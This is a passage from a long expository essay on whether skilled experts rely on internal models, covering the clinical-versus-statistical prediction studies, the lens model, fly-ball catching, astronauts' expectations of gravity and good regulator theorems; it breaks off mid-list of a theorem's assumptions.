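Experiments with a simulated sugar factory tested more directly whether people can control something by remembering cases. In 1984, Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent asked volunteers to keep the factory's output at 9,000 tons by choosing how many workers to employ. The volunteers did not know the rule that the computer used, which was, in thousands of tons and hundreds of workers:

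new output = 2 × workers − previous output + a random −1, 0 or 1

The minus sign makes the factory awkward to run. If output is 6,000 tons and the manager hires 900 workers, output rises to about 12,000 tons. If the manager then keeps the same 900 workers, it falls back to about 6,000.

With practice, the volunteers became better at reaching the target but no better at answering questions about how the factory behaved. Explaining how it worked improved people's answers but not their control. Practice may have given the volunteers an internal model they couldn't describe. Or they may have had no such model and just remembered what had worked, such as hiring 800 workers when the previous output was 7,000.

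Zoltan Dienes and Richard Fahey tested the second explanation in 1995. Someone who had learned the rule, even if they couldn't state it, should do about as well in new situations as in familiar ones. But people chose well mainly in situations they had already met and handled correctly. A simulated learner that stored successful cases in a table and looked up the current situation there reproduced much of their performance.

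The factory is unusually easy to run from remembered cases, because its output can take only 12 values, from 1,000 to 12,000 tons. A table with one good choice for each value would be enough. A chess master can't rely on a table of whole positions, because most games soon reach a position the master has never seen. Recognition can explain skill at chess only if the remembered patterns are small or flexible enough to appear again in new games.

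## The case that experts weigh a few cues, inconsistently

Research on recognition began with people of undoubted skill, such as chess masters. The American psychologist Paul Meehl studied clinicians, whose record of predicting how patients, students and prisoners would turn out was less certain. His 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple formulas. According to Kahneman and Klein, the formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only some of the clinicians' information.

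*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average, and substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Clinicians were about as accurate as the formulas in many of the other studies and more accurate in some.

Meehl, Lewis Goldberg and Robyn Dawes drew a third view of expertise from results like these, in which experts judge by a few cues, give each a rough weight, and apply the weights differently from one day to the next. Experts may feel they have a rich picture of the case, but it adds little to their accuracy. Kahneman had this feeling in the 1950s, while assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt he knew each candidate and could predict how they would do in combat. Results from the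 training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He called this unfounded confidence the "illusion of validity".

### Twenty-nine psychologists and their models

Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, asked whether a formula could improve on an expert without using any information about the right answers. He used data that Meehl had collected on 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics. Each patient had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis, which involves losing touch with reality, or neurosis, an older term for milder conditions such as chronic anxiety. Each had also taken the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire that gives 11 scores.

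Twenty-nine clinical psychologists with widely varying experience rated each patient from these profiles alone, on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Meehl had chosen the task because clinicians believed that the pattern of scores mattered more than the individual scores. If they were right, a formula that only added up the scores should do badly.

Goldberg then built a model of the judge for each psychologist, a statistical formula fitted to that person's past judgements:

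predicted rating = *w*₁ × score 1 + *w*₂ × score 2 + … + *w*₁₁ × score 11 + a constant

He chose the weights, *w*₁ to *w*₁₁, to match the psychologist's ratings as closely as possible, without using the diagnoses. Even so, 25 of the 29 models predicted the diagnoses more accurately than the psychologists they copied. The table gives accuracy as a correlation, where 0 means the predictions are unrelated to the diagnoses and 1 means they match perfectly.

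| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Best possible weighted sum of the 11 scores | 0.46 |
| Three scores added and two subtracted | 0.44 |
| Most accurate model of a judge | 0.43 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Average rating of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Model of that average rating | 0.33 |
| Typical model of a judge | 0.31 |
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
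| Least accurate model of a judge | 0.16 |
| Least accurate psychologist | 0.14 |

A formula can look accurate merely because it is tested on the same cases it was fitted to. Goldberg checked for this by fitting the models to half of the patients and comparing them with the psychologists on the other half. The models were still more accurate in 86% of the comparisons, and in 72% when he fitted them to only a tenth of the patients.

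Goldberg's explanation is that a clinician "has his days". Suppose a psychologist rates the same profile 7 on Monday and 5 on Friday, when tired. The difference cannot reflect anything about the patient, so it can only make the ratings less accurate. The model gives the profile the same rating every time.

Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists also cancels out most of these random errors, and it worked better than modelling a typical psychologist. The average rating was slightly more accurate than a model fitted to it (0.35 against 0.33), so the psychologists seem to have shared a little valid knowledge that a weighted sum of the scores could not capture.

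### The lens model

Psychologists separate inconsistency from this kind of extra knowledge with the lens model, which they developed from the work of Egon Brunswik. Its name comes from a diagram in which the cues stand like a lens between the judge and the thing being judged. One formula uses the cues to predict the truth, and another uses the same cues to predict the judge. The judge's accuracy, *r*, is then:

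*r* = *G* · *R*ₑ · *R*ₛ + *C* · √(1 − *R*ₑ²) · √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

- *r* is the correlation between the judgements and the truth.
- *R*ₑ is the correlation between the truth and the best weighted sum of the cues. It measures how predictable the world is from those cues.
- *R*ₛ is the correlation between the judgements and the weighted sum that best predicts them. It measures how predictable the judge is.
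- *G* is the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It is high when the judge weights the cues much as the world does.
- *C* is the correlation between the errors of the two formulas. It is positive when the judge departs from the judge's formula in the same direction as the truth departs from the world's formula, and so measures valid knowledge that the weighted sums miss.

The accuracy of the model of the judge is *G* · *R*ₑ, because the model applies its formula with perfect consistency. Suppose *R*ₑ and *R*ₛ are both 0.8 and *G* is 0.9. If *C* is 0, the judge's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.576, while the model's is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If *C* is 0.5, the judge gains 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.18 and reaches 0.756, which is higher than the model's 0.72. With these figures, the two are equally accurate when *C* is 0.4.

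In Goldberg's study, the typical psychologist had a *G* of 0.68, an *R*ₛ of 0.77 and a *C* of 0.08, and *R*ₑ was 0.46. By the equation, these averages imply that the models gained about 0.07 by being consistent but lost about 0.05 by leaving out the knowledge that *C* measures. The models were still more accurate, but by much less than if the psychologists had known nothing beyond the weighted sum. At one of the seven sites, where *C* averaged 0.19, the typical psychologist scored 0.20 and the typical model 0.13.

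*C* is usually small. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined results from 259 judgement tasks and found an average *C* of 0.05. (The 2008 journal version covers 249 tasks.) On average, judges scored 0.55 and models of the judges scored 0.64. But many of the tasks were laboratory exercises, and Karelaia and Hogarth assumed *C* was 0 when a paper gave no value for it. The average *C* was 0.03 for novices and 0.17 for experts. In the example above, a *C* of 0.17 would raise the judge's score to 0.64, which is still below the model's 0.72.

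On the tasks that experts performed, though, the models' advantage over them was only 0.01, compared with 0.11 over novices. Experts were also more consistent than novices once Karelaia and Hogarth allowed for differences between the tasks. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, found a similar gap in 52 more realistic tasks, where the models' advantage averaged 0.12 over novices and 0.03 over experts. ("Bootstrapping" usually means replacing judges with models of them.) Correcting for measurement error and similar problems raised the overall advantage from 0.07 to 0.23, although the corrected figure comes from a smaller set of tasks.

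So the evidence better supports the claim that a formula can match an expert than the claim that it will usually do much better. The judges who outperform their models aren't always experienced, either. In one of the studies that Kaufmann and Wittmann collected, judges outperformed their models by a wide margin when estimating people's IQs from inkblot tests. The margins were 0.14 and 0.17 for clinicians, and 0.19 for five students. In another study of clinicians doing the same task, the models outperformed the clinicians by 0.05.

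Even a large *C* could come from either an internal model or a cue that the researchers left out. Karelaia and Hogarth found that *C* averaged 0.13 when judges had to work out the cues for themselves and 0.03 when the experimenters supplied them. A judge may also follow a simple rule that a weighted sum cannot express, such as "ignore the other scores if this one is very high". Such a rule would also lower *R*ₛ. Researchers often call *R*ₛ "consistency", but a judge with a low *R*ₛ may be following such a rule consistently.

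An apparent *C* can also come from a badly written formula. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a study by Robert Libby in which 43 bank loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right 74% of the time and their models 72%, and 77% of the officers did better than their own models. But many of the ratios were very unevenly spread. When Goldberg rescaled them and refitted the models, 72% of the models did better than the officers. One ratio, assets to liabilities, was right 80% of the time on its own.

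### How little the weights matter

To test whether a model of the judge captures the expert's wisdom and removes the noise, Dawes and Bernard Corrigan generated 10,000 formulas with random weights for each of five sets of data. They randomized only the size of each weight and kept every cue counting in the right direction, so that higher test scores always raised a student's predicted grades. They also tried giving every cue the same weight. In both cases they first put the cues on a common scale, because adding a test score of 700 to a grade average of 3.5 would make the grade average almost irrelevant.

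| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
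| Staff ratings of Oregon graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values assigned to ellipses in an experiment | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

Random weights did about as well as weights taken from the judges, and equal weights did better in every row. In three of the four rows that allow a comparison, they also did better than weights fitted to the true outcomes. Fitted weights depend heavily on the cases used to calculate them, and Dawes estimates that they need 15 or 20 cases per cue to outperform equal weights.

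The exact weights matter so little because different weighted sums of the same cues tend to agree. Suppose two people predict from the same two uncorrelated cues, *X* and *Y*, measured on a common scale. If one uses 2*X* + *Y* and the other uses *X* + 2*Y*, their predictions still correlate at 0.80. If the cues tend to rise and fall together, the predictions agree even more closely.

This weakens the idea that Goldberg's models had captured special expertise, because a formula needed little from the psychologists beyond knowing which scores point towards psychosis. It also strengthens the case against experts, because they can do worse than a formula that nobody has tuned. Only 5 of Goldberg's 29 psychologists did better than equal weights. The comparison for the Oregon graduate students is less reliable, because Dawes could use the admissions committee's ratings for only 23 of the 111 students.

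Dawes argues that experts are good at choosing and reading cues but bad at combining them. He cites Hillel Einhorn's study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. Doctors examined each patient's biopsy, recorded several features, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. These ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula using the recorded features did predict survival. A model of the doctors' overall ratings would not have helped, because it would have consistently reproduced ratings that were almost unrelated to survival.

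Someone without medical training could not have recorded those features. Dawes similarly thinks a chess grandmaster's advantage lies in seeing the board in a way that brings out the right moves. This part of the view fits with recognition. The view conflicts with the idea of an internal model when it claims that experts gain little from putting the cues together into a picture of the case.

### Predicting a judge without explaining one

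In 1923 Henry Wallace, later vice-president of the United States, suggested using weighted sums to find out "what is on the corn judge's mind". But in 1960 the psychologist Paul Hoffman called such formulas "paramorphic", meaning that they reproduce a person's judgements, though not necessarily the thinking behind them.

The ellipses in the last row of Dawes's table show that a model can predict values well without matching how they were produced. The experimenters gave each ellipse the value *ij* + *jk* + *ik*, where *i*, *j* and *k* stand for its size, shape and greyness. Adding the three features with equal weights, without multiplying any of them, gave predictions that correlated with these values at 0.97.

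A weighted sum can also reproduce the estimates of someone who is tracking a hidden state. Operator B corrects the leak estimate by half the prediction error each minute. Written out in full, this means:

leak estimate = ½ × (2 − latest change in level) + ¼ × (2 − previous change) + ⅛ × (2 − the change before that) + …

A researcher who fitted a formula to B's estimates on ordinary days could predict them perfectly, so *R*ₛ would be 1. The researcher might conclude that B was only weighting gauge readings, although B has an internal model of the tank. The formula stops predicting B's estimates when someone shuts off the draw and the tank starts to gain 7 litres a minute. B expects this gain and keeps the leak estimate at 3, but the formula gives ½ × (2 − 7) + ½ × 3 = −1, which would mean that water was flowing in through the leak.

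Inconsistency isn't evidence against an internal model either. If B made careless arithmetic slips, a formula fitted to B's estimates would average them out and might do better than B on an ordinary day. Goldberg's result therefore shows that the psychologists applied their knowledge unreliably, but it doesn't show whether that knowledge took the form of weights, patterns or a model of the patient's mind.

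Most of the studies also gave judges little reason to track a changing hidden state. The typical judge in Kaufmann and Wittmann's collection read written profiles and rated each one. The profiles did not change as the judge read them, and the judge could not do something to the patient and watch what happened. Kaufmann and Wittmann also left out studies in which judges received feedback. A few studies in the collection used weather forecasters, who are more likely to track a changing hidden state. In one study of four forecasters, two of them students, the models predicted temperature and rain as well as the forecasters did, but no better. This tie could occur whether or not the forecasters had a mental model of the atmosphere.

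The studies are stronger evidence against trusting an expert's feeling of insight. If Goldberg's psychologists did form a rich picture of each patient, it did not help them outperform a sum of five scores. This may be partly because the outcomes were hard to predict from the available information by any method. One dean objected that a formula's predictions had a correlation of only 0.4 with later staff ratings of students, compared with 0.2 for the admissions committee's predictions, and that "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes answered that the dean was assuming the rest of the variation could be predicted. A correlation of 0.4 accounts for 16% of the variation between students, and much of the other 84% may depend on luck and later events.

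### Broken legs

Meehl himself gave the best-known argument for sometimes overruling a formula. In his example, a formula correctly predicts that a professor goes to the cinema almost every week, but this morning the professor broke a leg. Anyone who knows this should ignore the formula and predict a night at home. Broken legs are so rare that the formula's designers may never have included them, but a person who understands what a trip to the cinema involves can predict the effect of one without having seen a case before.

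An expert with an internal model should have an advantage in such cases, as Operator B does the first time someone shuts off the draw. Recognition would help only if the expert had met something similar. This advantage would barely show up in the usual studies, because a decisive fact that occurs once in 500 cases has little effect on a correlation across all of them. In many studies such a fact could not appear at all, because the judges received only the cues the researchers had chosen.

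Meehl replied that clinicians see too many broken legs. A real broken leg is easy to verify, and its effect on going to the cinema is clear. A clinician who overrules a formula because a patient seems unusually motivated is relying on something much less certain. Suppose a formula gets 70 of 100 yes-or-no predictions right, and an expert overrules it 12 times. Two of these cases are real broken legs, so the expert corrects two wrong predictions. In the other ten, the formula would have been right seven times, its usual rate, so the expert gets only three right by reversing them. The expert gains two correct predictions and loses four, so the total falls from 70 to 68.

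The studies in Meehl's 1954 review support this reply. The clinicians often had information that the formulas did not, so they had a chance to notice broken legs, and they still did worse. Any real ones they spotted helped too little to make up for their other errors.

Experts may also find it hard to learn that they overrule formulas too often, especially when they seldom find out what happened afterwards. Dawes points out that people easily remember striking cases in which a formula would have been wrong. They can also make their own predictions come true. A waiter who expects a table to tip badly may serve it less attentively, receive a small tip, and feel vindicated. Dawes knew of one hospital that tried Goldberg's five-score formula and dropped it because it made obvious errors, although neither he nor Goldberg had heard of a clinician who did better than the formula.

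## The case that skill needs no internal model

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, argued that an expert who is performing fluently does not consult anything, whether an internal model, stored patterns or weighted cues. In their view, skilled people see what a situation requires and do it.

Dreyfus (2002), in *Intelligence without representation*, divides the path to expertise into five stages, which learning to drive illustrates. A novice follows rules such as "shift to second gear at ten miles an hour". An advanced beginner also listens to the engine. A competent driver who takes a motorway exit too fast thinks about the speed and the road surface, then decides whether to brake. A proficient driver senses the danger at once but still has to decide what to do. An expert senses it and slows down correctly, usually without noticing.

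This sounds like recognition, and Dreyfus uses the same estimate of 50,000 types of chess position. But Simon thought experts store patterns and match new situations to them. Dreyfus, following the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, thinks experience changes how the situation looks to the expert and what it seems to demand. He compares this with training a simple neural network. Each example adjusts the strengths of the connections, and the network then responds to new inputs without looking up any of the old ones.

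Dreyfus argues that experts can tell whether they are getting closer to a goal without representing it. He gives the example of a soap bubble, which forms a sphere because each bit of the film responds to the forces around it, although no part of the film contains a plan of a sphere. A tennis player's arm may settle into a good stroke in a similar way, with the player sensing only whether the movement is getting better or worse. Dreyfus suggests that brain activity could work like a ball rolling downhill, since the slope under the ball is enough to move it towards the bottom.

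### The world as its own model

Rodney Brooks reached a similar conclusion by building robots. Many earlier robots used their sensors to build a map, planned a route on it and then moved, so the plan could fail if someone moved a chair in the meantime. Brooks argued that it was better to use the world as its own model, by sensing it again whenever the robot needed to know something.

Herbert, a robot from Brooks's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collected empty drinks cans from offices. Its arm started to reach when the wheels stopped turning, and its hand closed when something broke a beam of light between the fingers. The arm's controller could detect that the robot had arrived, so it needed no message from the wheels.

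Brooks rejected only some kinds of internal model. A history of these ideas, also called *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his later complaint that critics had misread him. He had rejected the detailed, objective models of traditional AI and explicit representations of goals, but he allowed for "representations which are partial models of the world".

An operator can keep the level in the leaking tank steady without a model. Suppose the operator opens the reserve valve slightly whenever the level is falling and closes it slightly whenever the level is rising. If the adjustments are small enough, the valve will settle at 1 litre a minute, exactly replacing what the tank loses. Anyone who knows the other flows could then calculate the leak from the valve's position, but the operator never has to. The same method works if the leak grows. It also works if the machinery downstream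 draws off more than the plant's figures show, in which case Operator B's model would be wrong.

### Catching a fly ball

The best-studied example of this kind of control is a fielder running to catch a high ball in baseball or cricket. *Embodied Heuristics* quotes the biologist Richard Dawkins, who thought a catcher unconsciously does something equivalent to solving differential equations. *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* sets out this account, in which the fielder perceives the ball's initial speed and direction, simulates its flight, runs to the landing point and waits.

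Early in a ball's flight, a fielder has very little information about where it will land. *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball* (McLeod and Dienes, 1996) describes three balls launched at 45° towards a fielder 45 metres away, at about 22, 24 and 26 metres a second. They land 5 metres in front of the fielder, at the fielder's feet and 5 metres behind. Their paths are almost identical for the first 0.84 seconds, but most competent fielders have started running by then.

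There is a simpler method. Suppose a ball leaves the bat with upward speed *u* and horizontal speed *v*, and ignore air resistance. If *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, the ball's height after *t* seconds is:

*y* = *ut* − ½*gt*²

The ball lands at time *T* = 2*u*/*g*, so the height can also be written as ½*gt*(*T* − *t*). The ball still has to travel a horizontal distance of *v*(*T* − *t*). For someone standing at the landing point, the tangent of the ball's elevation angle α is the height divided by this distance:

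tan α = ½*gt*(*T* − *t*) ÷ *v*(*T* − *t*) = *gt*/(2*v*)

The unknown landing time cancels out, so the tangent grows at a constant rate of *g*/(2*v*) per second when seen from the landing point. Its growth speeds up or slows down when seen from anywhere else along the ball's line of flight. The table shows this for a ball with *u* and *v* both 20 metres a second. Taking *g* as 10, the ball lands after 4 seconds, 80 metres away.

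| Time | Tangent seen from 70 m (too close to the batter) | Tangent seen from 80 m (landing point) | Tangent seen from 90 m (too far back) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 2 seconds | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 3 seconds | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

A fielder should run back if the tangent of the ball's elevation angle is growing at an increasing rate, and forward if its growth is slowing. A fielder fast enough to keep the growth steady will meet the ball. The horizontal distance to the ball always equals its height above eye level divided by the tangent. If the tangent is about 1 near the end of the flight, a ball 2 metres above eye level is about 2 metres away, and a ball half a metre above is about half a metre away. Height and distance reach zero together, without the fielder predicting where or when.

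The physicist Seville Chapman published the basic geometry in 1968, but he assumed balls meet no air resistance and fielders run at a constant speed. Air resistance can shorten the flight of a well-hit baseball by up to 40%, and a fielder would have to know the landing point in advance to choose the right constant speed. McLeod and Dienes showed that the rule needs neither assumption. Any steady rate of growth works, and the fielder can change speed as often as necessary to maintain it.

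McLeod and Dienes tested the rule on six skilled catchers. A machine fired about 50 balls at each catcher from 45 metres away, varying the speed so that the balls landed up to 10 metres in front of or behind him. The researchers used video to work out each catcher's position and calculate the angle at which he was looking up. In a sample of 42 successful catches, only 3 departed reliably from steady growth.

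The catchers' running also suggests that they weren't heading for a known spot. Unless they had only a metre or two to cover, they were still moving when they caught the ball. In a second experiment, a higher launch gave one of them about 4 seconds instead of 3 to cover the same distance. He could have run to the spot and waited, but he ran more slowly and again arrived at the same moment as the ball. When another ball went over a catcher's head, the tangent grew faster and faster throughout the ball's flight, and he kept accelerating until the ball was out of reach.

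McLeod, Reed and Dienes, in *The Generalized Optic Acceleration Cancellation Theory of Catching*, extended the rule to balls hit to one side, where fielders also control how fast they turn to keep the ball in view. In one experiment, five cricketers each caught 40 balls that all followed the same path, so they could have learned where the ball would land. But they were moving at an average of 1.45 metres a second just before their first 12 catches and 1.62 metres a second just before their last 12, so they had not learned to run there and wait. Brown University (2010) reports that a virtual-reality test also favoured the rule over two rival theories.

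These results make a strong case that fielders don't need to predict the landing point. But McLeod and Dienes never asked the catchers where the ball would land, and accept that fielders might know and choose not to use the information. The rule also depends on watching the ball. In the 1954 World Series, Willie Mays made a famous catch after running with his back to the batter, so he must have guided at least part of that run in some other way.

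### Catches that anticipate

*The predictive outfielder* (2025) points out that rules like this one don't predict where the ball will be next, although a fielder needs time to plan and make a movement. That delay is a problem when the ball is moving fast. The University of Barcelona, where the study's researchers work, says their alternative model combines what the fielder sees with gravity, and can predict from an initial glance how a person will move. As with models of a judge, successful predictions don't prove that the fielder does the same calculation.

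Better evidence comes from changing gravity. *Gravity as a Strong Prior* (Jörges and López-Moliner, 2017) describes an experiment by McIntyre and colleagues on the Neurolab space shuttle mission. Astronauts caught a ball that moved down towards one hand at 0.7, 1.7 or 2.7 metres a second. On Earth the ball would have sped up as it fell, but in orbit it kept a constant speed. The astronauts started their catching movements too early compared with their timing on Earth.

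A calculation shows why assuming gravity would have this effect. Suppose someone starts to move when they judge the ball to be 0.2 seconds away. If they assume the slowest ball is accelerating under Earth's gravity, they will expect it to cover 34 centimetres in that time, so they will start when it is that far from the hand. But the ball moves at a constant 0.7 metres a second and takes 0.48 seconds to cover this distance, so they start more than a quarter of a second too soon. With the fastest ball, the error would be only 0.07 seconds.

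People judge constant speeds well and can time their movements accurately when a target moves horizontally. *Visual gravitational motion and the vestibular system in humans* therefore argues that if the astronauts had relied only on their eyes, they should have learned to time these catches too. McIntyre's team tested them on days 3, 9 and 15 of the flight. Their movements became smoother but still started too early on day 15.

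Researchers have found similar errors on Earth. In one experiment, volunteers watched a ball descend at constant speed on a screen and punched a real ball that dropped behind the screen. They punched too early, improved over five or six attempts, and then stopped improving. Robin Baurès and colleagues objected that the real ball was moving much faster than its image. In the slowest condition, the volunteers had 24 milliseconds to hit the real ball, but would have had 214 if it had moved at the speed of its image. This mismatch nearly disappeared when the image moved at 4.5 metres a second, but the volunteers still punched too early, so the mismatch can't explain the whole error.

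These experiments suggest that people have an internal model of falling objects, but the model may contain little more than an expectation that things speed up as they fall. The expectation is also very hard to change. Operator B would have corrected a wrong leak estimate within minutes, while the astronauts were still making the same kind of mistake after two weeks. Focus on Belgium's *In space, the brain continues to anticipate gravity* (2026) reports that astronauts who had spent months on the International Space Station still gripped objects more tightly than necessary, as if the objects might fall. These results are therefore much stronger evidence for an internal model than for tracking.

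Insects can use internal models too. In 2015, Matteo Mischiati and colleagues attached reflective markers to dragonflies to measure the movements of the head and body separately during a hunt. The dragonflies turned their heads in time to prevent most of the drift of the prey's image across their eyes, which required anticipating both the prey's path and the effect of their own turns. If they had only reacted to the prey, they would have turned their heads after the image had begun to drift. They relied on reactions mainly when the prey did something unexpected.

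Dreyfus often contrasts immediate, fluent action with slow calculation. A dragonfly does not seem to stop and reason, but these experiments suggest that an internal model can be part of fluent action. If so, an expert's feeling of responding directly to the world is weak evidence that no model is involved.

Webber (2002) similarly argues in *Doing without representation* that Dreyfus's examples show at most that skilled people can act without conceptual representations, such as the thought "my racket should be at right angles to the court". They may still have representations of other kinds. Dreyfus concedes that the brain states he describes could count as representations in a very weak sense, because they carry past experience into present action. Part of the dispute is about what "representation" means. An internal model has to do more than carry past experience, but it need not be conscious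 or made of concepts.

### Thinking while acting

Other philosophers deny that experts stop thinking. Barbara Montero, a former ballet dancer, argues in *Thought in Action* (2016) that experts often perform at their best while thinking about what they are doing. Wayne Christensen, John Sutton and Doris McIlwain propose that automatic processes mostly carry out the movements while the performer thinks about strategy and adjusts to the circumstances. For example, a mountain biker may balance without thinking but still think about which path to take around the next rocks and how fast to ride.

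In an informal experiment, the Dreyfus brothers had an international chess master add up numbers read aloud while playing a slightly weaker master. He "more than held his own", and they concluded that he could play fluently without time to analyse. Gobet and Chassy, in *Expertise and Intuition*, object that the brothers gave too few details to judge the result. In a larger, controlled experiment, players chose substantially worse moves when a second task occupied their working memory, and other studies have found that players get worse when they have less time to think. Gobet and Chassy accept that intuition is important, since grandmasters still play well at speed, but they argue that the brothers neglected analysis.

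They also find little evidence for the five stages. Someone can be fluent in one part of a field and hesitant in another. Physics experts also think about problems more abstractly than novices do, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that learners stop thinking abstractly as they gain skill.

### From fly balls to diagnoses

Catching suits direct control unusually well. The fielder can usually see the ball throughout its flight. The changing angle shows which way to run, and running changes the angle immediately, so a fielder who sets off too slowly can correct the mistake during the same catch.

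People seem to switch methods when they lose sight of the ball. Bosco, Delle Monache and Lacquaniti (2012), in *Catching What We Can't See*, asked volunteers to intercept simulated fly balls under normal gravity, double gravity or none, and hid part of the flight in some sessions. When the volunteers couldn't see the ball, they relied mostly on prediction. Those who had not yet seen the altered flights made errors consistent with assuming normal gravity, while those who had seen them in full also used what they had learned. A model of gravity let the volunteers act without seeing the ball, but it also caused errors when gravity changed.

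Some medical work resembles catching a visible ball. A doctor can raise the dose of a blood pressure drug step by step until the readings come down, without estimating what caused the high pressure. But when a patient's blood pressure falls during an operation, the cause may be internal bleeding or too much anaesthetic, and the monitor could show the same pressure in both cases. Bleeding calls for fluids or blood and a search for the source, while too much anaesthetic calls for a lower dose. The reading alone doesn't show which treatment is needed, so the doctor has to judge the hidden cause from other signs.

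A doctor may not need an internal model to suspect internal bleeding. A familiar combination of signs may bring it to mind, as Simon's view would suggest. Patricia Benner applied Dreyfus's five stages of skill to nursing and supported them with group interviews, detailed observations and nurses' personal histories. Such evidence can show that experienced nurses feel they grasp a patient's condition at once, but not whether they also keep an estimate of something they can't see.

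Doctors can also follow Brooks's advice and look again, as some control-room operators look up a value instead of remembering it. A scan may reveal a hidden bleed. But the doctor first has to suspect a bleed and decide where to scan, and the patient may not be able to wait for the result.

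## Whether competent action requires a model: the theorems

Fielders can catch a ball without predicting where it will land, so competent action doesn't always require an internal model. But a fielder has one goal and can usually see the ball. Since 1970, researchers have tried to prove that agents (people or systems that choose actions) must have a model to do well at harder tasks. If a proof of this kind applied to experts, good performance alone would show that an expert has a model.

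### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, made the best-known attempt. In their set-up, the state of a system and the action of a regulator together determine an outcome. The regulator succeeds if the outcome varies as little as possible, which they measured by its entropy:

*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*)

Here *p*(*z*) is the probability of outcome *z*. Entropy is zero when the same outcome happens every time. The theorem concerns the simplest of the regulators that minimize entropy. This regulator always takes the same action *r* when the system is in the same state *s*, so *r* = *h*(*s*) for some function *h*.

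Suppose the flow into a tank is high on half of all days. On those days, closing a valve keeps the level steady and opening it makes the tank overflow. On the other days, the level stays steady either way. An operator who tosses a coin on high-flow days will see a steady level 75% of the time and an overflow 25% of the time, so the outcome has an entropy of 0.81 bits. Always closing the valve on those days reduces the entropy to zero. In general, a regulator that mixes actions with different outcomes can lower the entropy by favouring one of them. If the actions have the same outcome, switching between them adds complexity without changing the entropy.

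But Conant and Ashby require only that a "model" have the form *r* = *h*(*s*), as Operator A's rule for the reserve valve does. In the example above, welding the valve shut would give a steady level every day, and the welded valve would count as a model of the tank. Low entropy isn't necessarily good, either. If the operator could also make the tank overflow on low-flow days, flooding the plant every day would give zero entropy too.

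The proof also lets the regulator respond directly to the system's state, so it never has to estimate a hidden state. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that more complicated regulators could do equally well without being models, although their title covers every good regulator. They still concluded that a successful and efficient brain must learn by forming models of its environment. According to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, their paper has more than 1,700 citations, and people still debate whether it proves the claim in its title.

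Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a version that covers every good regulator, but with a different meaning of "model". They show that an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as new input arrives. The observer supplies this interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial. The welded valve, for example, never changes, so its "belief" about the tank never changes either.

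Control theory has a related result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976. Roughly, if a controller completely cancels a lasting disturbance, and still does so when the system it controls differs slightly from its specification, then the controller must contain something that can produce the same kind of signal as the disturbance. To cancel a constant leak, it needs something that can hold a constant value. The operator who adjusts the reserve valve until the level is steady has this, because the valve stays in position and keeps supplying 1 litre a minute. To cancel a tide, a controller would need something that oscillates at the tide's frequency. The principle does constrain the controller's structure, but the model it requires can be very small, such as a valve's position. Virgo and colleagues add that attempts to generalise Conant and Ashby's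 theorem, including this one, often need strong assumptions.

### One summary for many goals

*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) gives conditions under which a regulator has to form a model. The regulator must store a summary of what it has observed before it learns which goal the summary is for.

Suppose a night operator studies the gauge log and leaves a note for the day operator, who won't see the log. The log may indicate a 60% chance of a large leak on one night and an 80% chance on another. If the day operator only ever has to decide whether to call a fitter, which is worthwhile whenever the chance is above 50%, the note can read "call" on both nights. But if the manager may instead ask whether to replace the pipe, which is worthwhile only above 70%, the note has to distinguish 60% from 80%. With enough possible decisions, every difference in probability will matter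 to at least one of them, so the note has to distinguish every probability.

Wentworth also requires the summary to be as short as possible, so it leaves out anything in the log that doesn't affect the probabilities. The summary then corresponds one to one with the probabilities of the system's possible states given the data. The night operator could write the summary in code, but each set of probabilities would need its own code word.

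This result is much closer to tracking than the 1970 theorem is, because the summary amounts to an estimate of the hidden state. But the result assumes perfect decisions and the shortest possible summary. If the summary could be longer, the night operator could serve the day operator just as well by photocopying the whole log, without estimating anything.

### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

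Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, required neither perfect decisions nor short summaries. They proved that if an agent is good at enough goals with several steps, an outsider can work out from its choices how its environment behaves. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in.
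- The chance that an action leads from one state to another never changes, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent has at least two possible actions and doesn't choose at random.
- The agent can pursue many goals, each made up of a sequence of steps. The number of steps is the goal's depth.
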